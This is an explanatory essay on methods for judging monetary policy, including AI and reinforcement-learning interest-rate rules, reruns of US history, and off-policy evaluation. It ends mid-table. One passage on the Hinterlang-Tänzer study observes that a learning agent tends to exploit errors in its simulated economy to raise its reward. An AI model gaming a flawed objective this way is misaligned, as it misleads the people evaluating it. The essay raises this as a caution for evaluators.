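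Between 1879 and 1912, the United States had no central bank and its money supply depended on gold. For this period, Barnichon and Mesters use large gold discoveries, and the dates when large mines reached peak production, as sources of change in the money supply. Prospectors' luck in finding gold is unlikely to depend on the business cycle.

Using a different method for each period makes the periods harder to compare, so the paper also uses sign restrictions, which work in all four. With this method, a researcher specifies that a tightening of policy must immediately raise the short-term interest rate and slow money growth, and that after a year it must have lowered inflation and raised unemployment. The researcher then keeps every version of the statistical model that meets these conditions. This gives a range of answers, and it assumes that higher rates reduce inflation, which is part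 of what an evaluator might want to find out. The results were similar to those from the main methods.

Non-policy shocks need the same care, because an evaluator should not count the effects of policy as bad luck. Barnichon and Mesters use five kinds:

| Shock | How they identify it |
|---|---|
| Bank panic | A panic that began with a run on a particular institution or with events abroad, scaled by the rise in the yield gap between riskier and safer corporate bonds |
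| Government spending | News about future defence spending |
| Energy prices | A price above its highest or below its lowest level of the past three years |
| Inflation expectations | A change in expected inflation that past data and the other shocks do not explain |
| Productivity | The only kind of shock that changes output per hour permanently |

They then put the shocks into a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts each variable from recent values of all the variables, and follow the shocks' effects for 30 quarters. They assume that a policy shock cannot affect inflation or unemployment in the quarter it occurs.

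### The record of US monetary policy

The average error in the table below is an average of absolute values. The last column gives the lowest and highest estimates of the total loss that better use of the interest rate would have avoided.

| Period | Actual loss | Average reaction error | Best adjustment after bank panics | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold standard, 1879–1912 | 30.0 | 0.6 | −0.9 | 2.9 to 17.3 |
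| Early Fed, 1913–1941 | 164.0 | 0.5 | −1.2 | 66.1 to 101 |
| Post-war, to 1984 | 18.4 | 0.7 | not estimated | 3.1 to 11.0 |
| 1990–2019 | 6.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 to 2.6 |

The average error stayed at about 0.6 for a century and then fell to 0.2. Someone who looked only at actual losses would conclude instead that policy got much worse when the Fed opened and recovered after the war.

The largest change was for bank panics. The early Fed tended to raise its discount rate after a panic, and because prices were falling, the inflation-adjusted cost of borrowing rose even more. The best adjustment for that period was −1.2, with a 68% range of −1.9 to −0.8. For the period after 1990, which includes the 2008 financial crisis, it was −0.3, and the range, −0.8 to 0.2, includes zero.

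The avoidable loss from panics fell from 27.7 to 0.1, much further than the error did. This is because, for a single instrument, Δ equals τ² multiplied by R′R, the loss that a typical policy shock causes. R′R fell from 18.5 for the early Fed to 0.7 after 1990, so an equally large τ would have caused a far smaller loss in the later period. This also makes the errors harder to compare across periods. Barnichon and Mesters describe an adjustment of 0.5 as half a point on the response to a typical shock, but they scale policy shocks to their usual size in each period, and that size changed.

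The post-war Fed made an error as large as the early Fed's, but the consequences were much milder. When people came to expect higher inflation in the 1960s and 1970s, the Fed hardly moved its rate, although the best adjustment was +1.2. The avoidable loss from this error was only 1.7.

The identified shocks, including policy shocks, account for about 60% of the actual loss, ranging from about 40% under the gold standard to about 70% for the early Fed. Barnichon and Mesters cannot tell whether better policy would have reduced the rest, so their low estimate of avoidable loss includes none of it and their high estimate includes all of it. The range is so wide for the gold standard because the identified shocks account for the smallest share of the loss in that period.

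The evidence behind the early Fed's figures is thin because only five episodes identify its policy shocks: the first quarter of 1920, the third quarter of 1931, the first quarters of 1933 and 1937, and the third quarter of 1941. Every reaction error for that period depends on the R derived from these five quarters. The 1931 and 1933 episodes also fell during banking crises, so the effects of tight money are hard to separate from those of failing banks.

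Romer's more basic worry is that bad policy contributed to the economic collapse that helped to cause the panics of the 1930s. Some of them became full-scale panics because the Fed failed to lend to banks in trouble, which Congress had created it to do. If the method treats such panics as bad luck, it understates the Fed's responsibility. The same problem arises with inflation expectations, because they are likely to jump around more when policy allows inflation to fluctuate.

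Romer also points out that the method leaves out averages. It compares paths after shocks with paths without them, so it cannot detect a central bank that always keeps inflation too high. He attributes about a quarter of the actual loss in the post-war period to average inflation above 2%. He also asks how wide the margins of error around the bounds are, since the study does not report them. He values the study more as a first pass at a powerful method than for its conclusions about the Fed.

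### Noise in the estimated effects

An error in R can make adjusting policy worse than leaving it alone. In Romer's example the right adjustment was 0.6/0.3, or 2 points. If chance made the estimated effect of policy 0.1 instead of 0.3, the formula would give 6 points. A bank that followed it would move inflation from 0.6 above target to 1.2 below, raising its squared loss from 0.36 to 1.44.

In *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics*, Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026) prove that the expected loss from using such estimates as if they were exact can be infinite. With more than one target, the rule that minimizes the worst-case loss is to ignore the estimates and leave policy unchanged. Because that rule ignores good estimates too, they instead suggest a dampened version of the formula, which makes smaller adjustments when the estimates are noisy. With one instrument,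 its worst-case loss is at most 10.4% above the lowest that any rule can guarantee.

Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, reach a similar conclusion by simulating settings that resemble US monetary policy. They compare the undampened formula with a cautious rule that allows for uncertainty. The cautious rule had the lower expected loss in 95.1% to 99.9% of the cases they drew. They also applied both to the start of 2006. Under the cautious rule, the Fed would have raised rates at first and eased later, whether it surprised markets each quarter or announced its plans in advance. The undampened formula's results differed greatly between those two approaches.

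Both papers are about choosing a policy, but an evaluator who grades one by its reaction error uses the same formula. A large error may mean that the bank reacted badly or that the data understated its instrument's effect. The distance to minimum loss is a square and cannot be negative, so noise makes the estimate positive even for a perfect rule. The Fed's small distances after 1990 are therefore compatible with no error.

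### Was the Great Moderation good policy?

US output and inflation became much steadier in the mid-1980s and stayed that way until the financial crisis, a period economists call the Great Moderation. Better policy could have caused this, but so could smaller shocks or changes in the structure of the economy, such as better inventory control.

In 2000, Clarida, Galí and Gertler made the best-known case for policy as the explanation. They estimated the Fed's rule before and after Paul Volcker became its chair in 1979, and found that the earlier Fed had raised its interest rate by less than inflation rose. If inflation rises by 1 point and the rate by only 0.8, the inflation-adjusted cost of borrowing falls, people spend more, and inflation rises further. Under Volcker and his successor, the Fed moved its rate by more than inflation changed. The Taylor principle, which holds that a central bank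 should do this, is a coarse test. As Barnichon and Mesters note, it identifies some bad rules but is little help in judging how close an acceptable rule comes to the best one.

Sims and Zha tested for luck more directly in *Were There Regime Switches in U.S. Monetary Policy?* (2006). They compared models in which the Fed's rule changed over time with models in which only the size of the shocks changed, and one of the latter fit the data best. When they allowed the rule to change as well, they found different policy regimes, but the differences were too small to explain the rise and fall of inflation in the 1970s and 1980s.

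*Has the Business Cycle Changed and Why?* (Stock and Watson, 2003) attributes 20–30% of the fall in volatility to better policy, another 20–30% to identifiable good luck (milder shocks to productivity and commodity prices), and the remaining 40–60% to "unknown forms of good luck". A companion paper from the same year, *Has the Business Cycle Changed?*, adds that a Fed that brought inflation under control did not necessarily stabilize output too, because the volatility of both depends on the structure of the economy and the shocks as well as on policy. The economist Brad DeLong, who discussed that paper, admitted that he would have bet serious money on the opposite result (DeLong, 2003, *Commentary*).

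The largest share in this account, "unknown luck", is also the least secure. It refers to the smaller forecast errors in Stock and Watson's models after the mid-1980s, which the two researchers could not explain. Federal Reserve History's *The Great Moderation* quotes an objection from Charles Bean, then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, that "shocks are not measured directly, only their consequences". Suppose that people trust the central bank to keep inflation low, so a rise in oil prices no longer sets off a round of wage increases. The forecast errors shrink, and a statistician attributes this to luck even though policy caused it. In the discussion of the companion paper (Kansas City Fed, 2003), a participant similarly argued that treating such shocks as independent of policy may greatly understate the role of better policy.

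The distance to minimum loss does not settle the dispute either. Between the post-war period and 1990–2019, the actual loss fell by 11.9, from 18.4 to 6.5. The bounds on avoidable loss imply that the avoidable part fell by as little as 0.5 (from 3.1 to 2.6) or as much as 10.5 (from 11.0 to 0.5), which is between 4% and 88% of the total fall. Even this range overstates policy's contribution, because avoidable loss also falls when shocks become smaller and each mistake does less damage. The reaction errors are better evidence that policy improved, but they don't measure how much of the calm came from that improvement.

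### Presidents and economic growth

The same problem arises whenever voters credit a government with the economy's performance. Blinder and Watson (2016), in *Presidents and the US Economy*, examined why the US economy had grown faster under Democratic presidents than under Republican ones. Their online appendix (Blinder and Watson, 2015, *Presidents and the U.S. Economy*) gives the figures for annualised growth in each quarter from 1949 to early 2013:

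| | Democratic presidents | Republican presidents |
|---|---|---|
| Quarters | 112 | 144 |
| Mean growth | 4.33% | 2.54% |
| Median growth | 3.81% | 2.90% |
| Standard deviation | 3.84 | 3.93 |

The gap in mean growth between Democratic and Republican presidential terms is 1.79 percentage points, but the gap in medians is about half that, so unusually good and bad quarters account for much of the gap in means. The 256 quarters come from only sixteen terms, seven Democratic and nine Republican. The Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, says the gap remains in later data.

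Blinder and Watson found that neither monetary nor fiscal policy had been systematically more expansionary under Democrats. The gap came mainly from milder oil shocks, faster productivity growth and better conditions abroad. Blinder told PBS, for *Getting lucky*, that some of the productivity advantage was also luck, since the commercial internet happened to arrive during the Clinton administration. Another possible factor was a self-fulfilling belief that the economy does better under Democrats. All these factors together explained little more than half of the gap, according to VoxEU's research summary, *US economy performs better under Democratic presidents*.

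The unexplained half contains everything the researchers did not measure, including other kinds of luck, so it would be a mistake to credit it to the presidents. The explained half is not all luck either, since a president's foreign policy can affect the price of oil. Blinder and Watson remove the influence of certain shocks and examine what remains, while Barnichon and Mesters examine the response to the shocks, which is closer to something a policy-maker chose. Barnichon and Mesters suggest using their method to compare presidents too, though sixteen terms would include few shocks of each kind.

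### Querying a learned system's rule

Evaluators can test how an AI system responds to an oil shock without waiting for one to happen, as they would have to with a committee. They can enter the same economic data with and without the shock and compare the interest rates the system recommends. They can also vary the size of the shock and the state of the economy, which matters because a neural network may ignore a small disturbance and overreact to a large one, a difference that averages over past shocks would hide.

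The economy's response to those rates still has to come from estimates. Suppose that a system's answers show that it would raise the rate by 2.5 points for each point of excess inflation, in an economy where Red has been in charge. Its rule is Red's rule plus one extra point for every point of inflation. From the table of Red's responses, inflation after a cost-push shock must satisfy

π = 0.889 − 0.074π

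which gives 0.828. Output would be 0.345 below normal and the loss 0.804, compared with Red's 0.840 and an attainable 0.800. The system would eliminate about nine-tenths of Red's shortfall. The evaluator needs Red's estimated impulse responses for this, but not a full model of the economy.

The equation is necessary because the system's actions would change the data it receives. If it were given the inflation that followed the shock under Red, it would recommend raising the rate by 2.22 points (2.5 × 0.889). If it had been setting the rate, inflation would have been lower, and it would have raised the rate by only 2.07 points. An evaluator who skipped the equation would overestimate how strongly the system would respond.

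The judgment then depends on whether estimates from when humans set policy still apply. They do if people respond only to the path of interest rates, whoever sets it. But investors may take a surprise rate rise by a respected committee as a sign that it foresees trouble, and the same rise by an AI system as a malfunction. Gathering enough evidence from the system's own term would take a long time. The early Fed's record contains only five usable policy shocks in 29 years, and a two-year trial might not include a bank panic.

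Operators could not learn R from the record of a system that never varies its answers, because the record would contain no policy shocks. A language model that gives varying answers would create them, but the variation would also increase the loss. In the example, random variation with a standard deviation of half a point would add about 0.006 to the loss, more than the 0.004 that the system loses through its imperfect rule. However, operators could identify the shocks without a historian or futures market. They can run the model many times on the same inputs, take the average as its rule, and treat the difference between that average and the rate it set as a policy shock. Kitagawa and Martinalli describe a related motive for experimentation, which is that today's intervention changes what a policy-maker will know about the economy later.

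Querying can also cover the blind spot that Romer identified. A system that consistently sets interest rates half a point too low in ordinary times could respond perfectly to every shock and still let average inflation drift up. The evaluator can check for this by asking the system what rate it would set when inflation and unemployment are both on target. Judging the answer requires an estimate of the normal interest rate, which is uncertain.

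Another approach compares results with intentions. *Evaluating Monetary Policy using Deviation Errors* (Korobilis and Thorsrud, 2025) measures the gap between the trade-off a central bank intended and the one it achieved, which should average zero if its strategy is optimal and unbiased. Korobilis and Thorsrud applied the measure to the central banks of Norway and New Zealand and found evidence that intended and achieved trade-offs aligned for New Zealand. A learned system could record its intended paths for inflation and unemployment at every decision, which would give an evaluator more information than most committees publish. But the gap in any one year would reflect both the system's errors and that year's shocks, so the average would mean little until the record was long.

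## Rerunning history under the system's policy rule

Impulse responses show how a rule handles a typical shock. Someone deciding whether to trust a system may want to know something more concrete, such as what inflation and output would have been if the system had set US interest rates from 1987 to 2007. A historical counterfactual simulates the path each would have taken. The evaluator replaces the central bank's rule with the system's and applies the same shocks in the same order, so that differences in luck don't affect the comparison. But the evaluator also needs equations for how the economy responds to interest rates, and any error in them affects the result.

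### How a rerun works

Suppose an evaluator has a few years of data on the inflation gap and on how far the interest rate was from its normal level. In those years, the central bank raised the rate by 1 point for each point of excess inflation. The evaluator wants to know how a system that raises it by 1.5 points instead would have done.

The evaluator starts by estimating an equation from the data. Suppose it is

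π(this year) = π(last year) − 0.5 × i(last year) + shock

The evaluator then uses each year's actual figures to predict the next year's inflation. The prediction error, or residual, counts as the shock for the predicted year. Finally, the evaluator starts again from the same initial inflation, sets the rate by the system's rule, calculates the next year's inflation from the equation, adds that year's shock, and repeats these steps for each later year.

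| Year | Actual gap | Actual rate | Predicted gap | Shock | Gap under the system | System's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | – | – | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | +1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.41 | −0.61 |

Over years 1 to 3, the squared gaps add up to 5 for the central bank and 2.56 for the system, or 49% less. In year 2 the system responds to a gap of only 0.38 because its earlier rate rises have removed most of the inflation that the central bank still faced.

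The residuals contain everything the equation leaves out, including the effects of its mistakes. If the true effect of the interest rate is 0.25 instead of 0.5, the same data imply shocks of 0.5, −0.5 and −0.75, the system's loss is 3.56, and the reduction is only 29%. Both equations reproduce the actual history perfectly once their own residuals are added back, so matching history under the old rule is no evidence that a rerun under the new rule is right.

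### A learned rule for the Federal Reserve

*Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning* (Hinterlang and Tänzer, 2021), a discussion paper from the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, is an early application to a learned system. A journal version followed in 2024. Hinterlang and Tänzer present the work as a demonstration of the method and say they do not mean to criticise the Fed.

The data cover 80 quarters, from the third quarter of 1987, when Alan Greenspan became chair of the Fed, to the second quarter of 2007, just before the financial crisis. The model of the economy has two equations, one for inflation and one for the output gap, which is the percentage difference between actual output and the level the economy can sustain. The interest rate takes at least one quarter to affect either variable.

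The researchers estimated their model of the economy twice, once with linear equations and once with two small neural networks, which can capture effects that vary with the state of the economy. The networks fit the data better, with a 25% lower average squared error, but they are also far more flexible. Their structure implies 52 adjustable numbers, compared with 12 in the linear version, and there are only 80 quarters of data to determine them.

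Hinterlang and Tänzer then trained reinforcement-learning agents to set the interest rate in each economy. Each training run lasted up to 50 quarters, with random shocks. The reward fell with the squared distance of inflation from 2% and of the output gap from zero, equally weighted, with an extra penalty for large misses. The agents were not given the economy's equations and could not set the rate below zero. Some of the resulting rules are linear and others are neural networks. All use current inflation and output, and some also use the previous quarter's figures.

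For the rerun, they compared these rules with the Fed's actual record and three rules written by economists. The best known is the Taylor rule, which raises the interest rate by 1.5 points for each point of excess inflation and by 0.5 points for each point of the output gap. The balanced-approach rule doubles the response to output, and the inflation-tilting rule raises the response to inflation to 2. The loss is the average of the two mean squared gaps:

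| Rule | Loss in the linear economy | Loss in the neural-network economy |
|---|---|---|
| Actual Fed policy | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Taylor rule | 1.96 | 7.36 |
| Inflation-tilting rule | 1.93 | 4.41 |
| Balanced-approach rule | 2.21 | 1.29 |
| Learned linear rule, current data only | 1.80 | 1.18 |
| Learned linear rule, with previous quarter | 1.87 | 1.24 |
| Learned neural-network rule, current data only | – | 1.04 |
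| Learned neural-network rule, with previous quarter | – | 1.08 |

Hinterlang and Tänzer report in their summary that the learned linear rules cut the Fed's loss by over 35% and the neural-network rules by over 43%. Both figures come from the neural-network economy. In the linear economy, the better of the two learned rules cut the loss by only 6%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats the first two figures but omits the 6%.

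### What the loss reductions establish

The choice of equations for the economy affects these results more than the learning does. The balanced-approach rule, which involves no training, cuts the Fed's loss by 32% in the neural-network economy but is the worst rule in the table in the linear economy. The Taylor rule roughly matches the Fed's record in the linear economy but has almost four times the Fed's loss in the neural-network economy. So large a loss is hard to believe, because the Taylor rule became famous for describing what the Fed actually did.

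Hinterlang and Tänzer trace the Taylor rule's failure to a peculiarity of the neural-network economy, in which a higher interest rate raises inflation when output is below its sustainable level. They suggest that this reflects the 1990s, when output recovered to that level from far below it while inflation fell, partly because computers became cheaper. Training may have led the network to link the fall in inflation to interest rates instead of cheaper technology. If so, cutting rates in a slump wrongly appears to raise output and reduce inflation at the same time, so any rule that responds strongly to output will look good. An agent that learns by trial and error is likely to find and exploit such an error, because doing so raises its reward.

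The scores also come from the same period as the data used to fit the equations. The agents trained on random shocks, so they did not memorise the historical sequence. But the economies in which they trained and were scored were fitted to the same 80 quarters, and the table scores each learned rule only in the economy that produced it. Hinterlang and Tänzer set aside the last 15% of the data when fitting the networks, and the networks beat the linear equations on that portion too. However, the researchers also used it to choose the size of the networks and when to stop training, so it was not an independent test. A good forecast of next quarter's inflation also does not show that the equation captures the effect of the interest rate correctly.

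Two further features of the comparison favour the learned rules over the Fed. The rules receive exact figures for the current quarter, based on an economy estimated from revised data, while the Fed worked from early estimates. The loss function also doesn't penalise large swings in the interest rate, which central banks usually try to avoid. Of the learned rules, the neural-network rule that uses the previous quarter's figures produced the largest swings in that economy, and its interest rate reached zero between 2002 and 2003. A fairer comparison would give the rules the data available at the time and penalise volatile rates.

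Hinterlang and Tänzer also tested their linear rules in 11 structural models, which derive the behaviour of the economy from assumptions about how households and firms make decisions. They calculated how much inflation and output would vary under each rule, compared with the Taylor rule. The results differ sharply from those of the rerun:

| Rule | Average variance in 11 models (Taylor rule = 1) |
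|---|---|
| Learned in the linear economy, current data only | 0.88 |
| Learned in the linear economy, with previous quarter | 0.79 |
| Learned in the neural-network economy, current data only | 1.11 |
| Learned in the neural-network economy, with previous quarter | 0.81 |
| Inflation-tilting rule | 0.85 |
| Balanced-approach rule | 0.96 |

The best linear rule in the neural-network rerun performs worst in this table. The two learned rules that use the previous quarter's figures do well, but the inflation-tilting rule does almost as well without any training. Of those two learned rules, the one from the neural-network economy gets its whole advantage over the Taylor rule from the eight models built after the financial crisis, and it ties with the Taylor rule in the three older models.

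This is the study's best evidence that a learned rule can work outside the economy that produced it. But it does not cover the neural-network rules behind the 43% figure, and testing those would have required more complex versions of the models. The models also omit each rule's constant term, which helps determine the average interest rate, and the zero limit on that rate.

*Teaching an Artificial Central Bank to Conduct Monetary Policy* (Flak, 2025), a later study still in preliminary draft, found a similar pattern with an agent trained in a simulated economy calibrated to US data. When the economy was linear, the agent only tied with the Taylor rule, although the agent had less information about the normal interest rate. Its loss was 11% lower than the rule's in the nonlinear economy that fitted the data best, and 49% lower in a more strongly nonlinear one. In a rough experiment with FRB/US,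 a large model the Fed uses, its loss was 5% lower. Learned rules therefore seem to gain most where the economy is strongly nonlinear, which is also where its equations are hardest to estimate.

Flak found that giving the Taylor rule a realistically noisy estimate of the normal interest rate raised its loss by 17%. That increase was larger than the agent's advantage over the Taylor rule with exact information. He also saw signs that the agent had adapted too closely to its simulator. When he gave it historical estimates of the output gap whose average and spread differed from those in training, its recommendations matched the Fed's decisions less closely.

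*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a 2025 euro-area extension in which a learned policy stabilised a simulated economy of two country blocs about as well as, or better than, a standard control method. None of these tests measures how a real economy responded to a learned rule.

### When people anticipate the new rule

Even equations that describe the past correctly can fail in a rerun. The Lucas critique matters more for a rerun than for a single decision, because a rerun changes the rule for decades. People who know about the new rule may set prices and wages differently even before the central bank does anything unusual.

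For example, suppose that a rise in costs directly adds 1 point to inflation this year. Firms also look ahead and raise their prices further, by half of the excess inflation they expect next year. A lenient central bank lets 80% of this year's excess inflation survive into the next year, while a strict one lets only 20% survive. The excess is gone by the third year in both cases. If r is the share that survives, this year's excess inflation must satisfy

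π = 1 + 0.5 × r × π

Inflation (π) is 1.67 this year and 1.33 next year under the lenient bank, compared with 1.11 and 0.22 under the strict bank. Inflation is lower under the strict bank from the start, before its policy has had time to work, because firms expect less inflation next year.

Now suppose that an evaluator has data from the lenient bank and reruns them with a strict system. The data show a residual of 1.67 in the first year, and the evaluator treats all of it as bad luck. But only 1 point of it was the rise in costs. The other 0.67 came from firms' expectations of a lenient policy, and it would have been smaller under the strict system. The error also works in the opposite direction when the past bank was strict and the system is lenient:

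| Past bank | System in the rerun | Inflation in the rerun | Loss in the rerun | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Strict | 1.67, then 0.33 | 2.89 | 1.28 |
| Strict | Lenient | 1.11, then 0.89 | 2.02 | 4.56 |

The second row shows the more dangerous case. In the rerun, a system that tolerates inflation benefits from the low inflation expectations its strict predecessor created, so an evaluator would see a moderate loss when the real loss would be more than twice as large.

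The size of the error depends on how quickly people notice the change. If firms did not know about the new system, the rerun would be accurate at first and less so as they learned about it. Hinterlang and Tänzer argue that the effect on their results should be small, because the Fed was already pursuing something like an inflation target throughout the period they studied. Yet one of their learned rules for the linear economy raises the interest rate by 2.54 points for each point of inflation, well above the Taylor rule's 1.5. Firms that understood such a rule might well have set their prices differently.

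### Building a new rule from past surprises

The standard response to the Lucas critique is to build a structural model with explicit expectations, change the policy rule, and solve the model again, but the result depends on how accurate the model is. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, show that the evaluator can sometimes avoid building such a model. The evaluator instead needs evidence on the effects of past policy shocks, including both changes that took effect immediately and those the central bank announced in advance.

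The argument assumes that policy affects households and firms only through the interest rates they face now and expect in future. They would then respond the same way whether those rates came from a new rule or from the old rule plus deliberate deviations. If the evaluator can find deviations that produce the same expected path of rates as the new rule, the economy's response to them is also its response to the new rule, and the evaluator doesn't need to know the equations behind that response.

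A two-year example shows the calculation. A rise in costs pushes inflation above target, and the old rule sets the interest rate equal to the inflation gap. The evaluator has estimated these effects:

| | This year's inflation gap | Next year's inflation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Path under the old rule | 2 | 1 |
| Effect of an extra point on this year's rate | −0.5 | 0 |
| Effect of announcing today an extra point on next year's rate | −0.4 | −0.5 |

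The new rule would set the rate at twice the inflation gap. To make the rule hold in both years, the evaluator must add 0.8 points to this year's rate and 0.5 points to next year's, with the second addition announced today. The inflation gap is then 2 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 1.4 this year, with a rate of 2.8, and 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 next year, with a rate of 1.5. The sum of squared gaps falls from 5 to 2.52.

The announcement is essential. An older method, which Christopher Sims and Tao Zha proposed in 1995, imposes the new rule through a fresh surprise each year. In the example, the first surprise would be 1 point and would lower this year's inflation to 1.5 instead of 1.4. Next year's inflation would be 0.75, as before. Inflation falls less this year because firms expect the old rule to return next year, so they do not hold back their prices. The new rule holds in the data, but people never expect it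 to. The resulting error may be negligible if the surprises are small, and it grows with the importance of expectations.

McKay and Wolf's result depends on the same two conditions as the distance to minimum loss: people respond only to the path of the interest rate, and the economy is roughly linear. Many standard models meet the first condition, including some in which people are not fully rational. It fails in models where people treat interest rates as clues to what the central bank knows, because changing the rule also changes what people can infer from each decision.

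Linearity lets the evaluator scale and add effects. In the example, an addition of 0.8 points has 0.8 times the effect of a full point, and the effects of the two additions sum. In a nonlinear economy, doubling a rise might more than double its effect, a cut might not have the opposite effect of an equal rise, and both might work differently in a slump. The evaluator would then need separate evidence for each size, direction and state of the economy. The evaluator would also have to account for uncertainty about the future, whereas in a linear economy the average expected path is enough.

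Linearity also limits the questions the method can answer. McKay and Wolf recommend the method for comparing how rules respond to ups and downs, and advise against using it for a change in the inflation target, which would alter the economy's normal state. But only the economy has to be linear. They note that the method can handle a nonlinear policy rule, such as one with a lower limit on the interest rate, without particular difficulty, so in principle it could also handle a neural network's rule. The evaluator would give the system a trial path for the economy, record the rates it chooses, recalculate the path those rates would produce, and repeat until the two paths match.

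The harder problem is getting enough evidence. The two-year example needed two kinds of policy shock. Matching any possible path over 40 quarters would take 40, each with a different effect on current and expected rates, but researchers have only a few. McKay and Wolf therefore choose the combination of available shocks that comes closest to satisfying the new rule in every period. They tried this with two shocks, one that changes the interest rate briefly and one that changes it more gradually, to see how several rules would have handled a fall in the productivity of investment. The two shocks reproduced most of the rules quite accurately, but not one that holds the interest rate fixed.

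### Brief and lasting changes in interest rates

Whether the available evidence is good enough depends on how long the new rule would keep interest rates away from their actual path. Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026), in *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals*, examine the main series of US policy shocks and find that nearly all changed the interest rate only briefly. Even those that researchers label as promises about future rates had fairly short-lived effects. The evidence is therefore much more useful for judging brief changes in rates than for judging changes that last for years or begin far in the future.

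The method uses evidence where it exists and structural models only to extend that evidence to lasting or delayed policy changes. It also needs forecasts of what would have happened under the old rule, but the evaluator does not have to work out whether each shock came from oil, banks or technology. In a simulation with seven kinds of shock, forecasts based only on output, inflation and the interest rate gave almost the same answer as forecasts based on full information.

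They use four models that match the evidence on brief changes about equally well to see how much the extension matters. One has a single typical household, and another has many households with different incomes and risks. The other two are versions of these in which price and wage setters give less weight to the distant future. These setters give an event one quarter ahead 65% of its full weight, so one four quarters ahead gets about 18%. The evidence on brief changes is barely enough to distinguish this behaviour from full foresight.

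They first ask how volatile the US economy would have been from 1960 to 2019 under the policy that best stabilises inflation, output and the interest rate, with equal weights on squared inflation, the squared output gap and squared changes in the rate:

| | Volatility of inflation | Volatility of output | Volatility of the interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 1.98 | 3.05 | 2.93 |
| Best policy, using only the evidence | 1.80 | 2.15 | 2.84 |
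| Best policy, range across the four models | 1.63 to 1.68 | 1.54 to 1.80 | 3.50 to 3.75 |

The evidence alone accounts for 60% to 71% of the fall in output volatility that the models predict. The models increase the predicted improvement but do not change its direction, and their results are largely consistent with one another.

In their second application, the Great Recession, Caravello and colleagues ask what the same policy would have done from the fourth quarter of 2008 to the first quarter of 2012 if interest rates could have fallen below zero without limit. It would have cut the rate to about −5%, making the output gap much smaller and inflation moderately higher. They conclude that the Fed's unconventional measures fell short by the equivalent of about 5 percentage points of rate cuts. All four models give similar paths, and so does the evidence used without a model.

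This agreement makes the result more credible, but all the versions assume linearity. Policy shocks are usually much smaller than 5 points, and nobody has observed how Americans would behave with a rate of −5%. They might, for example, withdraw their savings in cash. An evaluator could use the result to say that a system that recommended more stimulus in 2009 was right about the direction, but the exact amount is much less certain.

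Post-pandemic inflation produced the opposite result. Caravello and colleagues ask what policy would have looked best in the second quarter of 2021, given a forecast of persistently high inflation. In the two models with full foresight, the central bank should have set a lower path of interest rates than forecast and promised tighter inflation-adjusted conditions later. That promise alone would have held prices down, with little loss of output. In the model with a typical household that pays less attention to the future, the promise does not work, and the bank should have raised rates somewhat faster than forecast and accepted a weaker economy. The evidence alone gives an estimate between these two results and is not enough to establish which is right.

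Suppose two AI systems had advised the Fed that spring, one recommending lower rates with a promise to tighten later and the other recommending faster rises. An evaluator could rank either one first by choosing a different economic model, and data on past policy shocks could not show that the choice was wrong. The ranking depends mainly on how far ahead people look when they set prices, and hardly at all on whether households differ in income and risk. An evaluator should therefore test both systems in models with different assumptions about how far ahead people look, and report every result.

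The evaluator can tell beforehand whether this problem is likely to be serious by comparing the system's interest rates with the actual ones. If they differ for only a few quarters at a time, the evidence from past shocks may be enough. In Hinterlang and Tänzer's linear economy, the learned rules keep the interest rate higher on average over the whole 20 years than the Fed did or the economists' rules would have. Past policy shocks do not cover such a lasting change. The check in 11 structural models does not cover it either, because it drops the constant terms that help set the average rate.

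## Estimating results from decisions that someone else made

A rerun of history is only as accurate as its equations for how the economy responds to policy. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates how one rule would perform from data produced by another, and in its simplest form it needs no such equations. The evaluator finds occasions when the past decision-maker did what the system would have done, and uses the results of those decisions. Websites use this method to test new recommendation systems on old logs, and medical researchers use it to compare treatment rules. They have thousands or millions of decisions to draw on, while a central bank makes only a few a year.

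### Three ways to reuse a record

Suppose a record covers 20 quarters, ten with high inflation and ten with low. The central bank raised its rate in eight of the high-inflation quarters and two of the low-inflation ones. After a rise, the loss averaged 6 when inflation had been high and 2 when it had been low. An evaluator wants to know the average loss of a system that follows a simple rule and would have raised the rate every quarter. Half of the quarters had high inflation, so the answer is the average of 6 and 2, which is 4. Averaging the results of the ten actual rises gives 5.2, which is too high because eight of those rises came when inflation was high.

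*Importance weighting* corrects for this by giving each past decision a weight:

w = (probability that the system takes the action) / (probability that the past decision-maker took it)

A rise gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 when inflation was high and 1/0.2 = 5 when it was low. Quarters without a rise get zero. The weighted losses add up to 8 × 1.25 × 6 + 2 × 5 × 2 = 80, and dividing by 20 quarters gives the correct 4. For a sequence of H decisions, the weights multiply:

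estimated loss = (1/n) Σ (w₁ × w₂ × … × w_H) × L

where n is the number of sequences and L is the loss in each. The estimate is right on average if the evaluator has the right probabilities.

*Fitted value estimation*, also called the direct method, instead predicts the loss that follows each action in each situation. Here the predictions for a rise are 6 and 2, which again average 4. With a sequence of decisions, the evaluator starts from the last one and works backwards:

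Q_t(h, a) = average of L_t + Q_{t+1}(h′, a′) after action a in situation h

where h′ is the situation in the next quarter and a′ is what the system would do there. The average of Q₁ over the starting situations, with the system's first action, is the estimated loss. This method can use every quarter in the record, but the evaluator has to choose a form for the predictions. A straight line will mislead if a rate rise has a different effect in a slump.

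The *doubly robust* estimator starts with the fitted value and uses the weights to correct its errors:

V_t = Q_t(h_t, system's action) + w_t × [L_t + V_{t+1} − Q_t(h_t, a_t)]

Suppose the evaluator wrongly predicts a loss of 5 after every rise. The corrections are 8 × 1.25 × (6 − 5) = 10 and 2 × 5 × (2 − 5) = −30. They average −1 over the 20 quarters, which lowers the estimate from 5 to the correct value of 4. Now suppose the predictions are right, but the evaluator wrongly believes that the bank tossed a coin each quarter, so every rise gets a weight of 2. The prediction errors average zero in each situation, so the wrong weights don't change the estimate.

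| | Right probabilities | Wrong probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions | 4 | 4 |
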